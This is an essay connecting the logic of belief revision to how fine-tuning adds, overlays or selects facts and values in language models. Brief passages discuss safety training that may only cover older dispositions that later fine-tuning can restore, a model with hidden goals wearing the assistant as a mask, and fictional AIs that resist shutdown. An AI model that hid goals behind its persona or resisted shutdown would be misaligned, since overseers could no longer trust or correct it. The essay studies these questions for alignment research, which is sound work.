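# Adding Knowledge, Revising Beliefs, and What the Difference Means for Fine-Tuning Values

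## What it means to add to a model and to revise it

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, then train it further to make it answer questions or to change what it will and won't help with. Some of this later training adds something the model lacked, and some contradicts what it learned earlier. Logicians treat these as two different operations on a set of beliefs. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether the difference matters for a language model, and they care most about the answer for values, because developers rely heavily on late training to make models behave well.

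### How training changes a model

Everything a model has learned sits in its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a weight as the strength of a connection between two nodes in the network. During training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the actual text, computes a loss (a number that is high when the prediction was bad) and nudges the weights in the direction that lowers it. One such nudge is a gradient step, which Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, write as

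$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \nabla J(\theta_k)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $J$ is the loss, $\nabla J$ points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Nothing in the formula checks whether the new example contradicts what the model has already learned, so at this level adding a fact and overturning one are the same operation.

The stages of training differ in their data and in what the loss measures. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast general corpus. The result is a base model, which continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares how two models complete the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W.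 Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has also gone through the later stages of training, gives the name and the dates in office and stops.

Midtraining is further training on documents, between pretraining and the training of chat behaviour. Liu and colleagues note that the term has no standard definition; they use it for training on data that are more specialised than in pretraining but still mixed with general text. Everything after that is post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In SFT the model learns to reproduce example responses, and the loss is the negative log-probability of the example given the prompt. Next, preference optimization uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and trains the model to favour the one judged better. A common version, direct preference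 optimization (DPO), trains directly on the pairs, without the separate reward model that older methods need (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right.

These stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete pipeline, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining followed by 100 billion of midtraining. Its 32-billion-weight reasoning model took roughly 56 days to train, with about 47 spent on pretraining and the other document stages and about nine on post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which borrows the Olmo 3 recipe, uses 2.1 million examples in its supervised stage and 150 thousand pairs in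 its preference stage. So a developer who trains values in at the end uses little material compared with the earlier stages.

Many experiments use a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns only a correction to each large weight matrix. *An Empirical Analysis of Forgetting in Pre-trained Models with Incremental Low-Rank Updates* (2024) defines the correction as a product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ has $n$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $m$ columns, and $r$ is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with $r = 16$, LoRA learns about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

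Because all of a model's knowledge shares the same weights, learning one thing can damage another. Researchers call this interference, and Liu and colleagues put a bound on it. Let $J_P$ be the loss on the old data and $J_T$ the loss on the new. After one step on the new data,

$$J_P(\theta_{k+1}) - J_P(\theta_k) \le -\eta \langle \nabla J_P, \nabla J_T \rangle + \frac{L_P \eta^2}{2} \lVert \nabla J_T \rVert^2$$

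where both gradients are those at $\theta_k$ and $L_P$ limits how sharply the gradient of the old loss can change. When the two gradients point against each other, the first term turns positive and the bound leaves room for the old loss to rise. The second term grows with the size of the push and is there even without any conflict. It would be a mistake, though, to read "gradients in conflict" as "sentences in contradiction". Two perfectly compatible facts can pull a shared weight in opposite directions. Contradiction is a relation between contents, and how much trouble it causes in the weights is a separate matter.

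### Three updates side by side

An addition is an update that conflicts with nothing the model already holds. A revision contradicts something the model already holds, so the model must give up something it held before. Logicians also recognise contraction, which is giving up a belief without adopting its opposite. Here, a model "holds" something if it responds accordingly across a range of situations, whatever else may or may not be happening inside it.

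Learning a fact about a person who doesn't exist is an example of an addition. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-3.5 to turn real facts into ones that no model could have seen. For example, "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French" became "Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue is Sylvan". The paper sorts incoming information into novel, familiar and dissonant, and classes these invented facts as novel. This example isn't a perfectly clean addition, because Sylvan isn't among the languages that a model may roughly know to exist, but the model doesn't have to give up any particular belief about Sylvan Myrthil.

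*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of revision. The researchers take a model that has learned that cakes bake at 350°F, train it on the claim that they bake at 450°F, and test whether it believes the new claim. To believe it, the model has to give up the old temperature and change whatever depends on it, such as recipes, the code for a smart oven, and safety rules in a bakery kitchen. How hard that is depends on entrenchment, which is how strongly the model holds on to a belief when it has to give something up.

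Entrenchment comes in degrees, and in practice so does revision. Slocum and colleagues grade their false claims by how strongly they conflict with the model's earlier training. The claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 conflicts least. It is dated after the training data stop, so no text contradicts it, and learning it is close to an addition. A false report about a golfer's career in 2022 contradicts some text but no basic knowledge. The claim that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane sounds plausible at first but not on reflection. The claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law conflicts most, because it contradicts most of physics.

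The last update is a new stance on a moral question. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, contrast "What is the current immigration rate?", which has a factual answer, with "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", which calls for a judgement. They classify each response as supporting, neutral towards or opposing immigration, and define the model's value on the topic as the average probability of each stance over many prompts and responses:

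$$v_\theta(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\,[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,]_{s \in \{\text{support},\ \text{neutral},\ \text{oppose}\}}$$

with $T$ the topic, $x$ a prompt and $y$ the model's response. That is one way to measure a value. More generally, a value is a disposition to rank or choose outcomes, and a disposition is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way across a range of situations.

Suppose training raises a model's support for immigration from 30 per cent of its answers to 60. It is unclear whether this counts as a revision. A cake can't normally bake at both 350°F and 450°F, so a model that learns the second claim has to give up the first. But a model that supports immigration in three answers out of ten has made no claim that the new training directly contradicts. The training only changes how likely the model is to give each answer. For values, then, "contradicts" has to mean something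 looser than it does for oven temperatures, and how much looser is part of the dispute.

### What can become of the old behaviour

Suppose the cake training works and the model now answers 450°F to everyone who asks. We can't tell from that answer whether the model has kept 350°F. Clemente and colleagues recall that when people learned Pluto was no longer a planet, they remembered the old classification along with when it had applied. A model might do the same, or it might lose the old number altogether. To find out, we can try to bring back the old behaviour and see how hard that is.

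If the change was a replacement, restoring the old disposition takes as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. If it was an overlay, restoring the old disposition takes less, say, a few dozen examples where a fresh model would need thousands. The immigration case suggests another possibility. A base model has learned to continue speeches both for and against open borders, and fine-tuning may only settle which of the two it produces when a user asks. This is selection, a change in which of several learned dispositions the model expresses. If the change was selection, the old stance should come back easily, perhaps with no training at all if someone finds the right prompt, and the model should have been able to express the new stance before the update.

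On cost alone, selection will usually pass for an overlay. Telling them apart means examining the model before the update as well as after.

The test has practical problems. Deleting a LoRA adapter or reloading a saved copy restores the old model exactly but doesn't test the changed one, so the attempt has to start from the changed model and use prompts or further training. The comparison also needs a model that never had the old disposition. Filtering cake temperatures out of a training corpus would be possible with effort, but a corpus with no opinions about immigration is much harder to imagine. The difference in effort is also a matter of degree. A disposition that takes 95 per cent as much effort to restore as to teach from scratch strictly counts as overlaid, but nobody would worry about it much.

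A model answers "450°F" after replacement, after overlay and after selection, so we can't tell from its answers which one happened. *Represented but misread* (2026) makes the related point that post-training in general can change how a model reads out what it represents, so a wrong answer need not mean the information has gone. The same difficulty arises in arguments about what an AI assistant is. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe several possibilities. In one, the model is an alien creature (a "shoggoth") with goals of its own, wearing the assistant as a mask. In another, it is like an operating system, a neutral engine that runs the assistant as a simulated character and has no goals of its own. In between, a simple routing mechanism picks which character to put forward. Ordinary conversations with the assistant could look alike in all of these cases,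 and Marks and colleagues don't think the observations they review settle which is right.

### Why new values rarely arrive on empty ground

Facts about Sylvan Myrthil are easy to add because the corpus contains nothing about him. But the corpus already contains many conflicting values, since its text comes from millions of people who disagree about immigration, abortion, honesty and nearly everything else. To predict that text well, a model has to track who is speaking. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. It describes a view in which post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many such personas, and the assistant inherits whatever values the fragments contain, including some that nobody intended.

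The corpus also contains many descriptions of AI. Early in post-training, a model learns that the assistant is an AI, and Marks and colleagues argue that it then draws on how AIs behave in the corpus. Many of these AIs are bad examples, such as HAL 9000, the Terminator, and the machine that takes over the world to make paperclips. Training an assistant to accept being switched off therefore goes against a good deal of earlier text. Training a few other traits is closer to pure addition. Fiction has few examples of AIs coordinating with many copies of themselves or being at ease without lasting memory, and for traits like these Marks and colleagues recommend writing the missing examples and training on them.

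Their persona selection model is, as the name suggests, largely a theory of selection: pretraining teaches many characters, and post-training picks out and refines one. A strict version treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating. If $h$ is a hypothesis about what sort of character is speaking, then training on response $y$ to prompt $x$ shifts the weights of the hypotheses roughly as

$$P(h \mid x, y) \propto P(h \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, h)$$

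Characters who would have given that response become more probable and the others less, but a character is ruled out only if it could not have given the response. If fine-tuning did nothing else, old values would always be recoverable. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict version of this view somewhat too strong for the evidence.

Lambert has doubts about a related idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which the 2023 paper *LIMA* proposed. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with users. Lambert grants that a few thousand examples can change a model's manner a great deal. But reinforcement learning now takes a growing share of the computing power used to train leading models, and he expects the view that post-training draws out what is already there to hold mainly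 for lighter training recipes. Selection can explain less when a model learns more from scratch late in training.

A more basic objection to talk of revising values is that a base model may have none. It predicts text, so it will continue a speech for open borders or a speech against them, depending on which it is given. Marks and colleagues are wary of ascribing beliefs, goals or values to the underlying model, though happy to ascribe them to the characters it writes. On this view, the first round of value training has no settled stance to contradict, and trying to "restore the old value" would at most return the model to having no settled value.

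The objection is a good one against careless language, but the problem remains because a base model set up to answer as an assistant still gives some answers more often than others. This tendency is its pretraining prior, the behaviour it learned from its original corpus and falls back on where later training gives no guidance. Such a prior can be lopsided and stable enough to count as a disposition without amounting to a conviction. It also depends on how the question is framed. Bhatia and colleagues add the word "Response:" after each question to get stances out of base models at all, and another framing might produce a different distribution of answers. Anyone who claims that training overturned an old value therefore needs to specify the conditions under which the model showed that value before the training.

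Value training may replace the dispositions a model had before, cover them, or select among them, and the effect may vary with the value and the training method. Work on facts offers the clearest guide, because it is possible to say exactly which factual claims contradict each other, but it is useful only if values change in roughly the way beliefs do. If a developer's safety training replaces the earlier dispositions, later fine-tuning for some harmless purpose has nothing old to uncover. If it only covers them, or picks one character out of many, the earlier behaviour is still in the weights and somebody may bring it back, on purpose or by accident.

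## The logic of belief revision

In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published an exact theory of how beliefs about facts ought to change, now known by their initials, AGM. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) traces it to programmers' work on procedures for updating databases and to philosophers' work, above all Isaac Levi's in the 1970s, on when a change of mind is rational. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes, where a legislature can strike out one provision and find that two others still imply it. The same problem comes up in revising beliefs. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) credits AGM with the systematic foundations that earlier computational methods lacked. Logicians have since extended the model to preferences, though only with modifications.

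AGM describes an ideal reasoner. No person meets its standards, and language models were not designed to. It is still useful here because it distinguishes operations that training combines.

### Belief sets and what can happen to them

In AGM a belief is a sentence in a formal language, and $K$ is the set of all the reasoner's beliefs. $\mathrm{Cn}(A)$ is the set of all sentences that follow logically from a set of sentences $A$. $K$ counts as a belief set only if $K = \mathrm{Cn}(K)$, which means that it contains all its own consequences. Someone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* therefore also believes that either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote it. This is plainly unrealistic, and Levi replied that $K$ contains what a person is committed to believing, whether or not she has ever thought of it.

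The simplest operation is expansion, which adds a sentence $p$ and removes nothing:

$$K + p = \mathrm{Cn}(K \cup \{p\})$$

Expansion works well until $p$ contradicts $K$. Suppose a reasoner believes that cakes bake at 350°F and not at 450°F, then adds the belief that they bake at 450°F without giving up any old beliefs. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the reasoner ends up believing every sentence in the language.

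Contraction, written $K \div p$, removes $p$ and adds nothing. Deleting the one sentence isn't enough, because other beliefs may imply it, and then some of those have to go as well. Revision, written $K * p$, brings in $p$ while keeping the whole consistent. Levi proposed building it out of the other two, in what logicians now call the Levi identity:

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

To revise its beliefs, the reasoner first withdraws the negation of the new belief and then adds the new belief. Schulte's *How do the Harper and Levi Identities Constrain Belief Change?* gives an example with objects on a table. An agent believes that the first object is on the table ($a$) and the second is not ($\neg b$), then learns that the second is also on the table. Contracting by $\neg b$ leaves $\mathrm{Cn}(\{a\})$, and adding $b$ gives $\mathrm{Cn}(\{a, b\})$.

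The Harper identity, which goes back to William Harper, runs the other way and gets contraction from revision:

$$K \div p = K \cap (K * \neg p)$$

To stop believing $p$, the reasoner works out what it would believe if it learned $\neg p$, and keeps only the old beliefs it would still hold. In the table example, the beliefs before and after learning $b$ have $\mathrm{Cn}(\{a\})$ in common, which is the same contraction as before.

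### The postulates

AGM lays down conditions, called postulates, that any rational way of revising beliefs has to meet, but it doesn't prescribe one particular way. Revision has six basic postulates.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | $K * p = \mathrm{Cn}(K * p)$ | The result is again a belief set. |
| Success | $p \in K * p$ | The reasoner accepts the new belief. |
| Inclusion | $K * p \subseteq K + p$ | Nothing comes in beyond what $p$ and the old beliefs jointly imply. |
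| Vacuity | If $\neg p \notin K$, then $K * p = K + p$ | Where there is no conflict, the reasoner simply adds. |
| Consistency | $K * p$ is consistent if $p$ is | The result contains no contradiction unless $p$ is one. |
| Extensionality | If $p \leftrightarrow q \in \mathrm{Cn}(\varnothing)$, then $K * p = K * q$ | Logically equivalent inputs have the same effect. |

Two supplementary postulates deal with learning two things at once. Together they require that if $q$ is compatible with $K * p$, then revising by "$p$ and $q$" gives the same result as revising by $p$ and then adding $q$.

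The vacuity postulate distinguishes adding from revising. The operator $*$ covers both cases, but when $K$ doesn't contain $\neg p$, it reduces to expansion and no old belief has to be given up, as with Sylvan Myrthil and his invented mother tongue. Revision in the narrower sense occurs only when $K$ contains $\neg p$, so that some old belief has to be given up.

The postulates for contraction are similar in spirit. Contracting by $p$ yields a belief set that is a subset of the old one. The new set does not contain $p$ unless $p$ is a logical truth. If the reasoner did not believe $p$, nothing changes, and contracting by logically equivalent sentences gives the same result. A sixth postulate, recovery, is much more disputed.

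All of them rest on the idea that a reasoner should change as little as possible, but it isn't always clear which change is smallest. Schulte (2002), in *Minimal belief change, Pareto-optimality and logical consequence*, considers additions and retractions separately and shows that reducing one can increase the other. Suppose an agent believes that two objects are on the table and learns that at least one of them isn't. She could conclude that the second is missing, which keeps her belief about the first but adds a new belief about the second. Or she could suspend judgement about both, which adds less but gives up more, so neither change is smaller in both respects.

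The AGM postulates for revision also allow a reasoner to lose beliefs unrelated to the new information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they are satisfied by a reasoner that adds new information normally when there is no conflict, but discards everything except $\mathrm{Cn}(\{p\})$ when $p$ contradicts its beliefs. If learning that one bird is black contradicts its beliefs, for example, this reasoner also forgets the capital of France. Logicians have proposed extra conditions that protect unrelated beliefs, and these are compatible with AGM but not part of it. So a model could suffer severe interference when it learns something contradictory without violating any of the postulates in the table.

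### The black swan and the choice of what to give up

Gärdenfors illustrated the main difficulty with a bird caught in a trap. Suppose a reasoner believes the following:

- The bird in the trap is a swan.
- It comes from Sweden.
- Sweden is part of Europe.
- All European swans are white.

It follows that the bird is white. Then somebody looks into the trap, and the bird is black.

By the Levi identity, the reasoner must first contract by "the bird is white", which means giving up at least one of the four premises that together imply it. Logic doesn't settle which one, since dropping any of them is enough. The bird may not be a swan, or it may have flown in from somewhere else.

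AGM models the choice with remainders, the largest subsets of the old beliefs that no longer imply the unwanted sentence. If we treat the four premises as a plain list, there are four remainders, each missing one premise. A selection function picks the best remainders, and the reasoner keeps only the beliefs they share. A reasoner who picks one remainder loses one premise, and one who picks all four has nothing left. A reasoner who can't decide between doubting the bird's origin and doubting the rule about swans picks both of those remainders and loses both premises. This construction is called partial meet contraction, and a central theorem of the field shows that, on belief sets, it yields exactly the operations that satisfy the six basic contraction postulates. The postulates therefore don't determine which remainders to select, so that choice has to depend on something besides logic.

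Gärdenfors's proposal was entrenchment, an ordering of beliefs by how useful they are for inquiry and deliberation. When something has to go, the least entrenched belief goes first. Laws of nature explain a great deal, so a reasoner should generally keep them and give up single facts instead. Write $p < q$ for "$p$ is less entrenched than $q$". Among the conditions on the ordering, one is that if $p$ implies $q$, then $q$ is at least as entrenched as $p$. Another makes a conjunction only as entrenched as its weakest part. The rule for contraction is then

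$$q \in K \div p \iff q \in K \text{ and either } p < (p \vee q) \text{ or } p \in \mathrm{Cn}(\varnothing)$$

The last clause covers logical truths, which nobody can give up. The disjunction "$p$ or $q$" tests whether $q$ has better support than $p$.

Suppose the reasoner ranks the premises, from weakest to strongest, as the bird's Swedish origin, the rule about swans, the bird's species, and the geography of Europe. Its only grounds for "the bird is white" are the four premises together, so that belief is no more entrenched than the Swedish origin. "The bird is white or all European swans are white" follows from the rule alone, which makes it at least as entrenched as the rule and more entrenched than "the bird is white", so the reasoner keeps the rule. "The bird is white or it comes from Sweden" has no stronger support than the Swedish origin. The reasoner gives up the Swedish origin because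 this disjunction is no more entrenched than "the bird is white".

The reasoner then adds the belief that the bird is black. It still believes that the bird is a swan, that Sweden is in Europe and that European swans are white, so it now concludes that the bird does *not* come from Sweden. Nobody told it this. It inferred the opposite of an old belief from the new belief and the ones it kept.

A different ordering gives a different result. An ornithologist who watched the bird hatch in Sweden would give up the rule about swans instead, but she could keep the weaker claim that European swans outside Sweden are white, which was also in her belief set.

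AGM takes the reasoner's ordering of beliefs as given, whereas researchers have to infer a language model's ordering from how hard each claim is to dislodge. The two orderings may also differ. Gärdenfors ranked beliefs by their explanatory value, but a model could retain a claim simply because its training corpus repeated it many times.

### Do the old beliefs come back?

Recovery, the disputed postulate, concerns what happens when a reasoner withdraws a belief and later readopts it:

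$$K \subseteq (K \div p) + p$$

If someone gives up $p$ and then accepts it again, she also regains every belief she gave up with it. Sometimes this seems right. A person who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket, and then finds it there, has the same beliefs she started with.

In Sven Ove Hansson's counterexample to recovery, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son ($p$) and a daughter ($q$). A knowledgeable friend then tells her that the book is a historical novel, so she gives up even the belief that Cleopatra had a child ($p \vee q$). Later a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. By recovery, she should now believe again that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, although her only evidence for either was the novel.

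The problem comes from logical closure. Because the reader believed $p$, her belief set also contained the conditional "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". Recovery amounts to requiring that such conditionals survive the contraction. The reader no longer has any reason to believe this one, but it stays in the set, so when she learns that Cleopatra had a child, she concludes again that Cleopatra had a son. In a second, more troubling counterexample, someone believes that George is a mass murderer, then gives up the belief that he is a criminal at all. Under recovery, if they later learn that George is a shoplifter, they must conclude that he is a mass murderer.

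The recovery postulate is easier to criticize than to remove. An apparently weaker condition, core-retainment, lets the reasoner drop a belief only if it contributed in some way to implying the unwanted sentence, but on belief sets this condition implies recovery. An alternative called severe withdrawal avoids recovery but makes unrelated beliefs interfere with each other. Suppose a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. For at least one of these beliefs, giving it up would force her to give up the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still lists finding a plausible contraction without recovery, for belief sets, as an open problem. Schulte proves that, under mild assumptions, a contraction function can be obtained from a revision function through the Harper identity if and only if it satisfies recovery, so rejecting recovery means losing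 this easy way to derive contraction from revision.

Belief bases avoid the problem by dropping closure. A belief base lists the beliefs a reasoner holds independently, and all her other beliefs are derived from these. The Cleopatra reader's base is $\{p, q\}$. Contracting by $p \vee q$ removes both sentences, and the conditional about a son goes too, because it was derived only from $p$. When she then learns $p \vee q$, she believes it without regaining $p$ or $q$.

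Two people can also have the same belief set but different bases. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe's base contains the two beliefs separately. Bob's base contains the first belief and the principle that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. Their belief sets are identical until both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy. Abe then still believes that Ms Smith will vote for it, but Bob concludes that she won't. Two language models could likewise give the same answers to every question before an update and different answers afterwards.

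With a base, the reasoner can also reverse Levi's order, adding $p$ first and then removing $\neg p$, so that for a while it holds both. This is impossible with belief sets, because all contradictory belief sets are identical, but it is perhaps the more natural picture of a model halfway through training.

### New circumstances, repeated changes and unwelcome news

So far the reasoner has been correcting a mistake about an unchanging world. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon distinguished this from update, where the world has changed. For example, someone knows that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both. If she learns that there is a book, she concludes that there is no magazine. If she learns instead that somebody has just put a book there, she should conclude nothing about the magazine. One solution is to attach a time to each belief, so that the new information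 concerns a later moment and the old belief can remain true of the earlier one. People who learned that Pluto was no longer a planet, and remembered when it had been one, did something similar. When a training document has no date, it is unclear whether to revise or to update.

A second complication is that beliefs change more than once. The usual way to model this uses possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. The reasoner ranks all worlds by plausibility, with those that fit its current beliefs ranked as most plausible. Revising by $p$ means moving to the most plausible worlds in which $p$ is true:

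$$[K * p] = \min([p], \preceq_K)$$

where $[p]$ is the set of worlds in which $p$ holds and $\preceq_K$ is the ranking. This fixes what the reasoner believes next but leaves the *next ranking* open, and the reasoner will need one when more news arrives. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed in 1997 that learning $p$ should leave the order among the $p$-worlds unchanged, and likewise the order among the others. Two of their four postulates have the same conclusion:

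$$\text{If } q \vdash p \text{ or } q \vdash \neg p, \text{ then } (K * p) * q = K * q$$

A later report $q$ that is more specific than an earlier report $p$, or contradicts it, makes $p$ irrelevant. The other two postulates ensure that learning $p$ first never makes $q$ count more heavily against $p$.

In the cake example, a reasoner believes that cakes bake at 350°F, along with the recipes and oven code that go with it. It learns that cakes bake at 450°F, changes all of that, and then learns that the right temperature is 350°F. By the second case of the postulate, it ends up where it would have been if it had never heard of 450°F, and a single sentence has restored every recipe. A reasoner that had never held the old beliefs would have to learn the recipes separately. Judged by how little it took to restore the old state, the first change was an overlay, and it was an overlay because the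 reasoner followed Darwiche and Pearl's rules. The old beliefs had left the belief set but remained in the ranking, so the return of an old belief isn't in itself a sign that the revision went wrong. The reasoner that forgets everything when it meets a contradiction breaks these rules, because its forgetting also flattens the ranking. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) shows this violation with a two-variable example. Logicians still disagree widely, however, about how the ranking should shift.

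Success is the most controversial of the basic revision postulates, because it obliges the reasoner to believe whatever it hears. In Makinson's screened revision, the reasoner rejects any input that contradicts a protected set of core beliefs. In credibility-limited revision, it accepts only inputs from a set that it finds credible. Selective revision lets it accept only part of an input. Language models may not have stable core beliefs, at least in conversation. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) put pressure on models in several ways, for example by establishing that user and model were "friends" and that friendship requires trust, and describes initial positions that didn't survive the later challenges. Ordinary training has no step at which the model evaluates an example and can reject it, though models learn some examples much better than others.

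### Certainty in Bayesian epistemology

Bayesian epistemology replaces the belief set with a probability function. On learning $s$, the reasoner gives every proposition $x$ the new probability

$$p'(x) = \frac{p(s \wedge x)}{p(s)}$$

Bayesian conditioning handles gradual changes of mind that AGM can't express, but it can't handle news that contradicts a certainty, which is where AGM is strongest. If the reasoner was certain that $s$ was false, then $p(s) = 0$ and the formula is undefined. Once the reasoner has conditioned on $s$, it gives $s$ probability 1 and $\neg s$ probability 0, so it can never learn $\neg s$. It could keep some doubt about everything in advance, for example by giving a probability of 0.00001 to the Pope being a Hindu. It could then learn that the Pope is a Hindu, but it couldn't later discover that this report was false. Schulte therefore presents belief revision as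 an extension of Bayesian updating to news that had probability zero.

Counting a belief as full once its probability passes some threshold creates a different problem. With a threshold of 0.95, two propositions can each have a probability of 0.96 while their conjunction has only 0.94, so the reasoner believes each proposition but not their conjunction. A newer model avoids this by counting a belief as full only if its probability is 1 or differs from 1 by an infinitesimal. For consistent inputs, the changes in the model's full beliefs are exactly AGM revisions.

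A language model doesn't literally face the zero-probability problem, since the standard output layer gives every token a nonzero probability, but it may still fail to update as a good Bayesian would. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) gave models different kinds of evidence and measured their confidence and accuracy. Both were high when the evidence was true, but the models responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence, and irrelevant evidence lowered both measures.

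### Asking a language model to retract

A direct test of AGM on a language model would check each postulate separately. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) comes fairly close to doing this for contraction. In its simplest task, the model has to choose a candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority, and the model picks B. The experimenters then withdraw the statement about priority without asserting its opposite, and ask again. The answer should stay the same in the half of cases where B also has the highest score, and change in the rest.

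Ten open-weight models answered the first question almost perfectly. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1 per cent of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7 per cent when it should stay. The higher figure is less impressive than it looks, since a model that abandons B whenever anyone questions a reason for choosing it will do well on those cases without reconsidering anything. When the answer should stay, B still follows from what remains in the belief base, so models that dropped it gave up more than they had to. Letting the models reason briefly before answering raised the lower figure to 74.5 per cent. They showed the same bias on two sets of logic puzzles, but on a test of tracking events over time they did slightly worse when the answer should change.

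Telling the models to review the remaining evidence improved performance on cases where the answer should stay the same by only 3.2 percentage points, averaged over four tasks and five models. Fine-tuning on the task helped much more, but the gains on other tasks were modest and variable. The experiment tests revision within a conversation, where the withdrawn statement stays in the context and the weights don't change. A model could be bad at this and still revise well under training, or the reverse.

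Models also have trouble with extensionality, the postulate that rewording new information shouldn't change the resulting beliefs. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* reviews work which found that modern models answer simple factual questions fairly consistently when the questions are reworded or translated, but are less consistent on controversial topics. This isn't a direct test of the postulate, because it rewords the question and not the new information. But if a model's answers depend on the wording, it is hard to establish what the model believed before or after an update.

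### Retraction and the gradient step

Under the Levi identity, a learner revises a belief by detecting that a new claim conflicts with something it believes, retracting enough to remove the conflict, and then adding the claim. Training does not follow these steps. Peter Hase and colleagues have criticised methods for editing single facts in language models partly because those methods inherit the unsolved problems of belief revision.

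Aravanis offers what looks like a counterargument. He studies small networks with inputs and outputs of 0 or 1, whose behaviour a logical formula can describe completely, and treats that formula as the network's belief set. For any weight update that takes the network from $K_1$ to $K_2$, there are sentences $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ such that

$$K_2 = (K_1 * \varphi_1) \div \varphi_2$$

Every step of training is then a revision followed by a contraction. But Aravanis constructs the sentences for these two operations from the network's behaviour before and after the step, so they describe the change and don't produce it. In one example, a network with three inputs learns to output 1 when at least two of them are 1. It starts by outputting 1 for every combination of inputs, which in this scheme means having no beliefs. It reaches the right function in three transitions, each of which only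 rules out more cases, so the network adds beliefs without giving any up.

A gradient step may more closely match what logicians call improvement, which makes a sentence more plausible without yet making it a belief. Later inputs can then establish the sentence more easily. If the match holds, many small steps towards 450°F would change the model's ranking well before they changed its answer.

What a single step does to the old answer is easy to calculate. The model gives each possible next token $j$ a score $z_j$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_j$. If the training text continues with token $y$, the slope of the loss is

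$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \mathbf{1}[j = y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the token in the text and 0 for all others. Treat each temperature as a single token, and suppose the model gives "350" a probability of 0.90 and "450" a probability of 0.04. Training on "450" then pushes its score up with a force of 0.96 and pushes the score of "350" down with a force of 0.90. The old answer does lose ground, simply because the probabilities have to add up to one. But the step pushes down every other continuation too, in proportion to its probability, including a harmless "a" from "a moderate temperature" that contradicts nothing. And it puts no separate pressure on the beliefs that supported 350°F, such as how fast sugar burns. Those change only as far as they happen to share weights with the answer.

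## Whether values change the way beliefs do

The study of belief revision grew partly out of law. No observation could show that a rule such as "shops must close on Sundays" is false, yet legislatures repeal such rules, and judges have to work out what remains. *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic* (Alchourrón and Makinson, 1981) studies two problems that this creates.

Derogation is the removal of a norm from a legal code. Suppose a parliament repeals a rule that shops must close on Sundays, but the code still makes shops close on public holidays and still counts Sunday as a public holiday. Shops must stay closed on Sundays until either of those provisions is removed too. Alchourrón and Makinson decide which to remove by ranking the provisions, and they use that ranking to rank the possible remainders of the code. If the holiday closing rule is a statute and the provision that counts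 Sunday as a holiday is a local regulation, the local regulation is removed. The black swan example poses the same problem, except that the choice there depends on explanatory value instead of legal rank.

To handle the other problem, a code that contradicts itself, they define "delivery", which uses the ranking to draw conclusions from the contradictory code. For finite inconsistent codes, derogating and then selecting a remainder is exactly as powerful as delivery. We therefore may not be able to tell from what the law ends up requiring whether a legislature removed a provision or a higher one merely outranked it. In later work on legal change, Maranhão and colleagues likewise distinguish between acts that exclude a rule from the legal order and acts that modify its effects.

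### Revising a ranking

Sven Ove Hansson extended the approach to preferences in 1995. A preference compares two alternatives, and many preferences make up a ranking. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) describes four kinds of change in Hansson's theory. A person can acquire a preference (revision) or lose one (contraction), and the set of alternatives can grow or shrink.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff describe a shopper who likes mustard A better than B, and B better than C. Then she comes to like C better than A. If she reverses only that comparison, her preferences run in a circle, A over B over C over A. She has to change another preference to keep them transitive, just as people revising their beliefs may have to give up others to keep them logically consistent.

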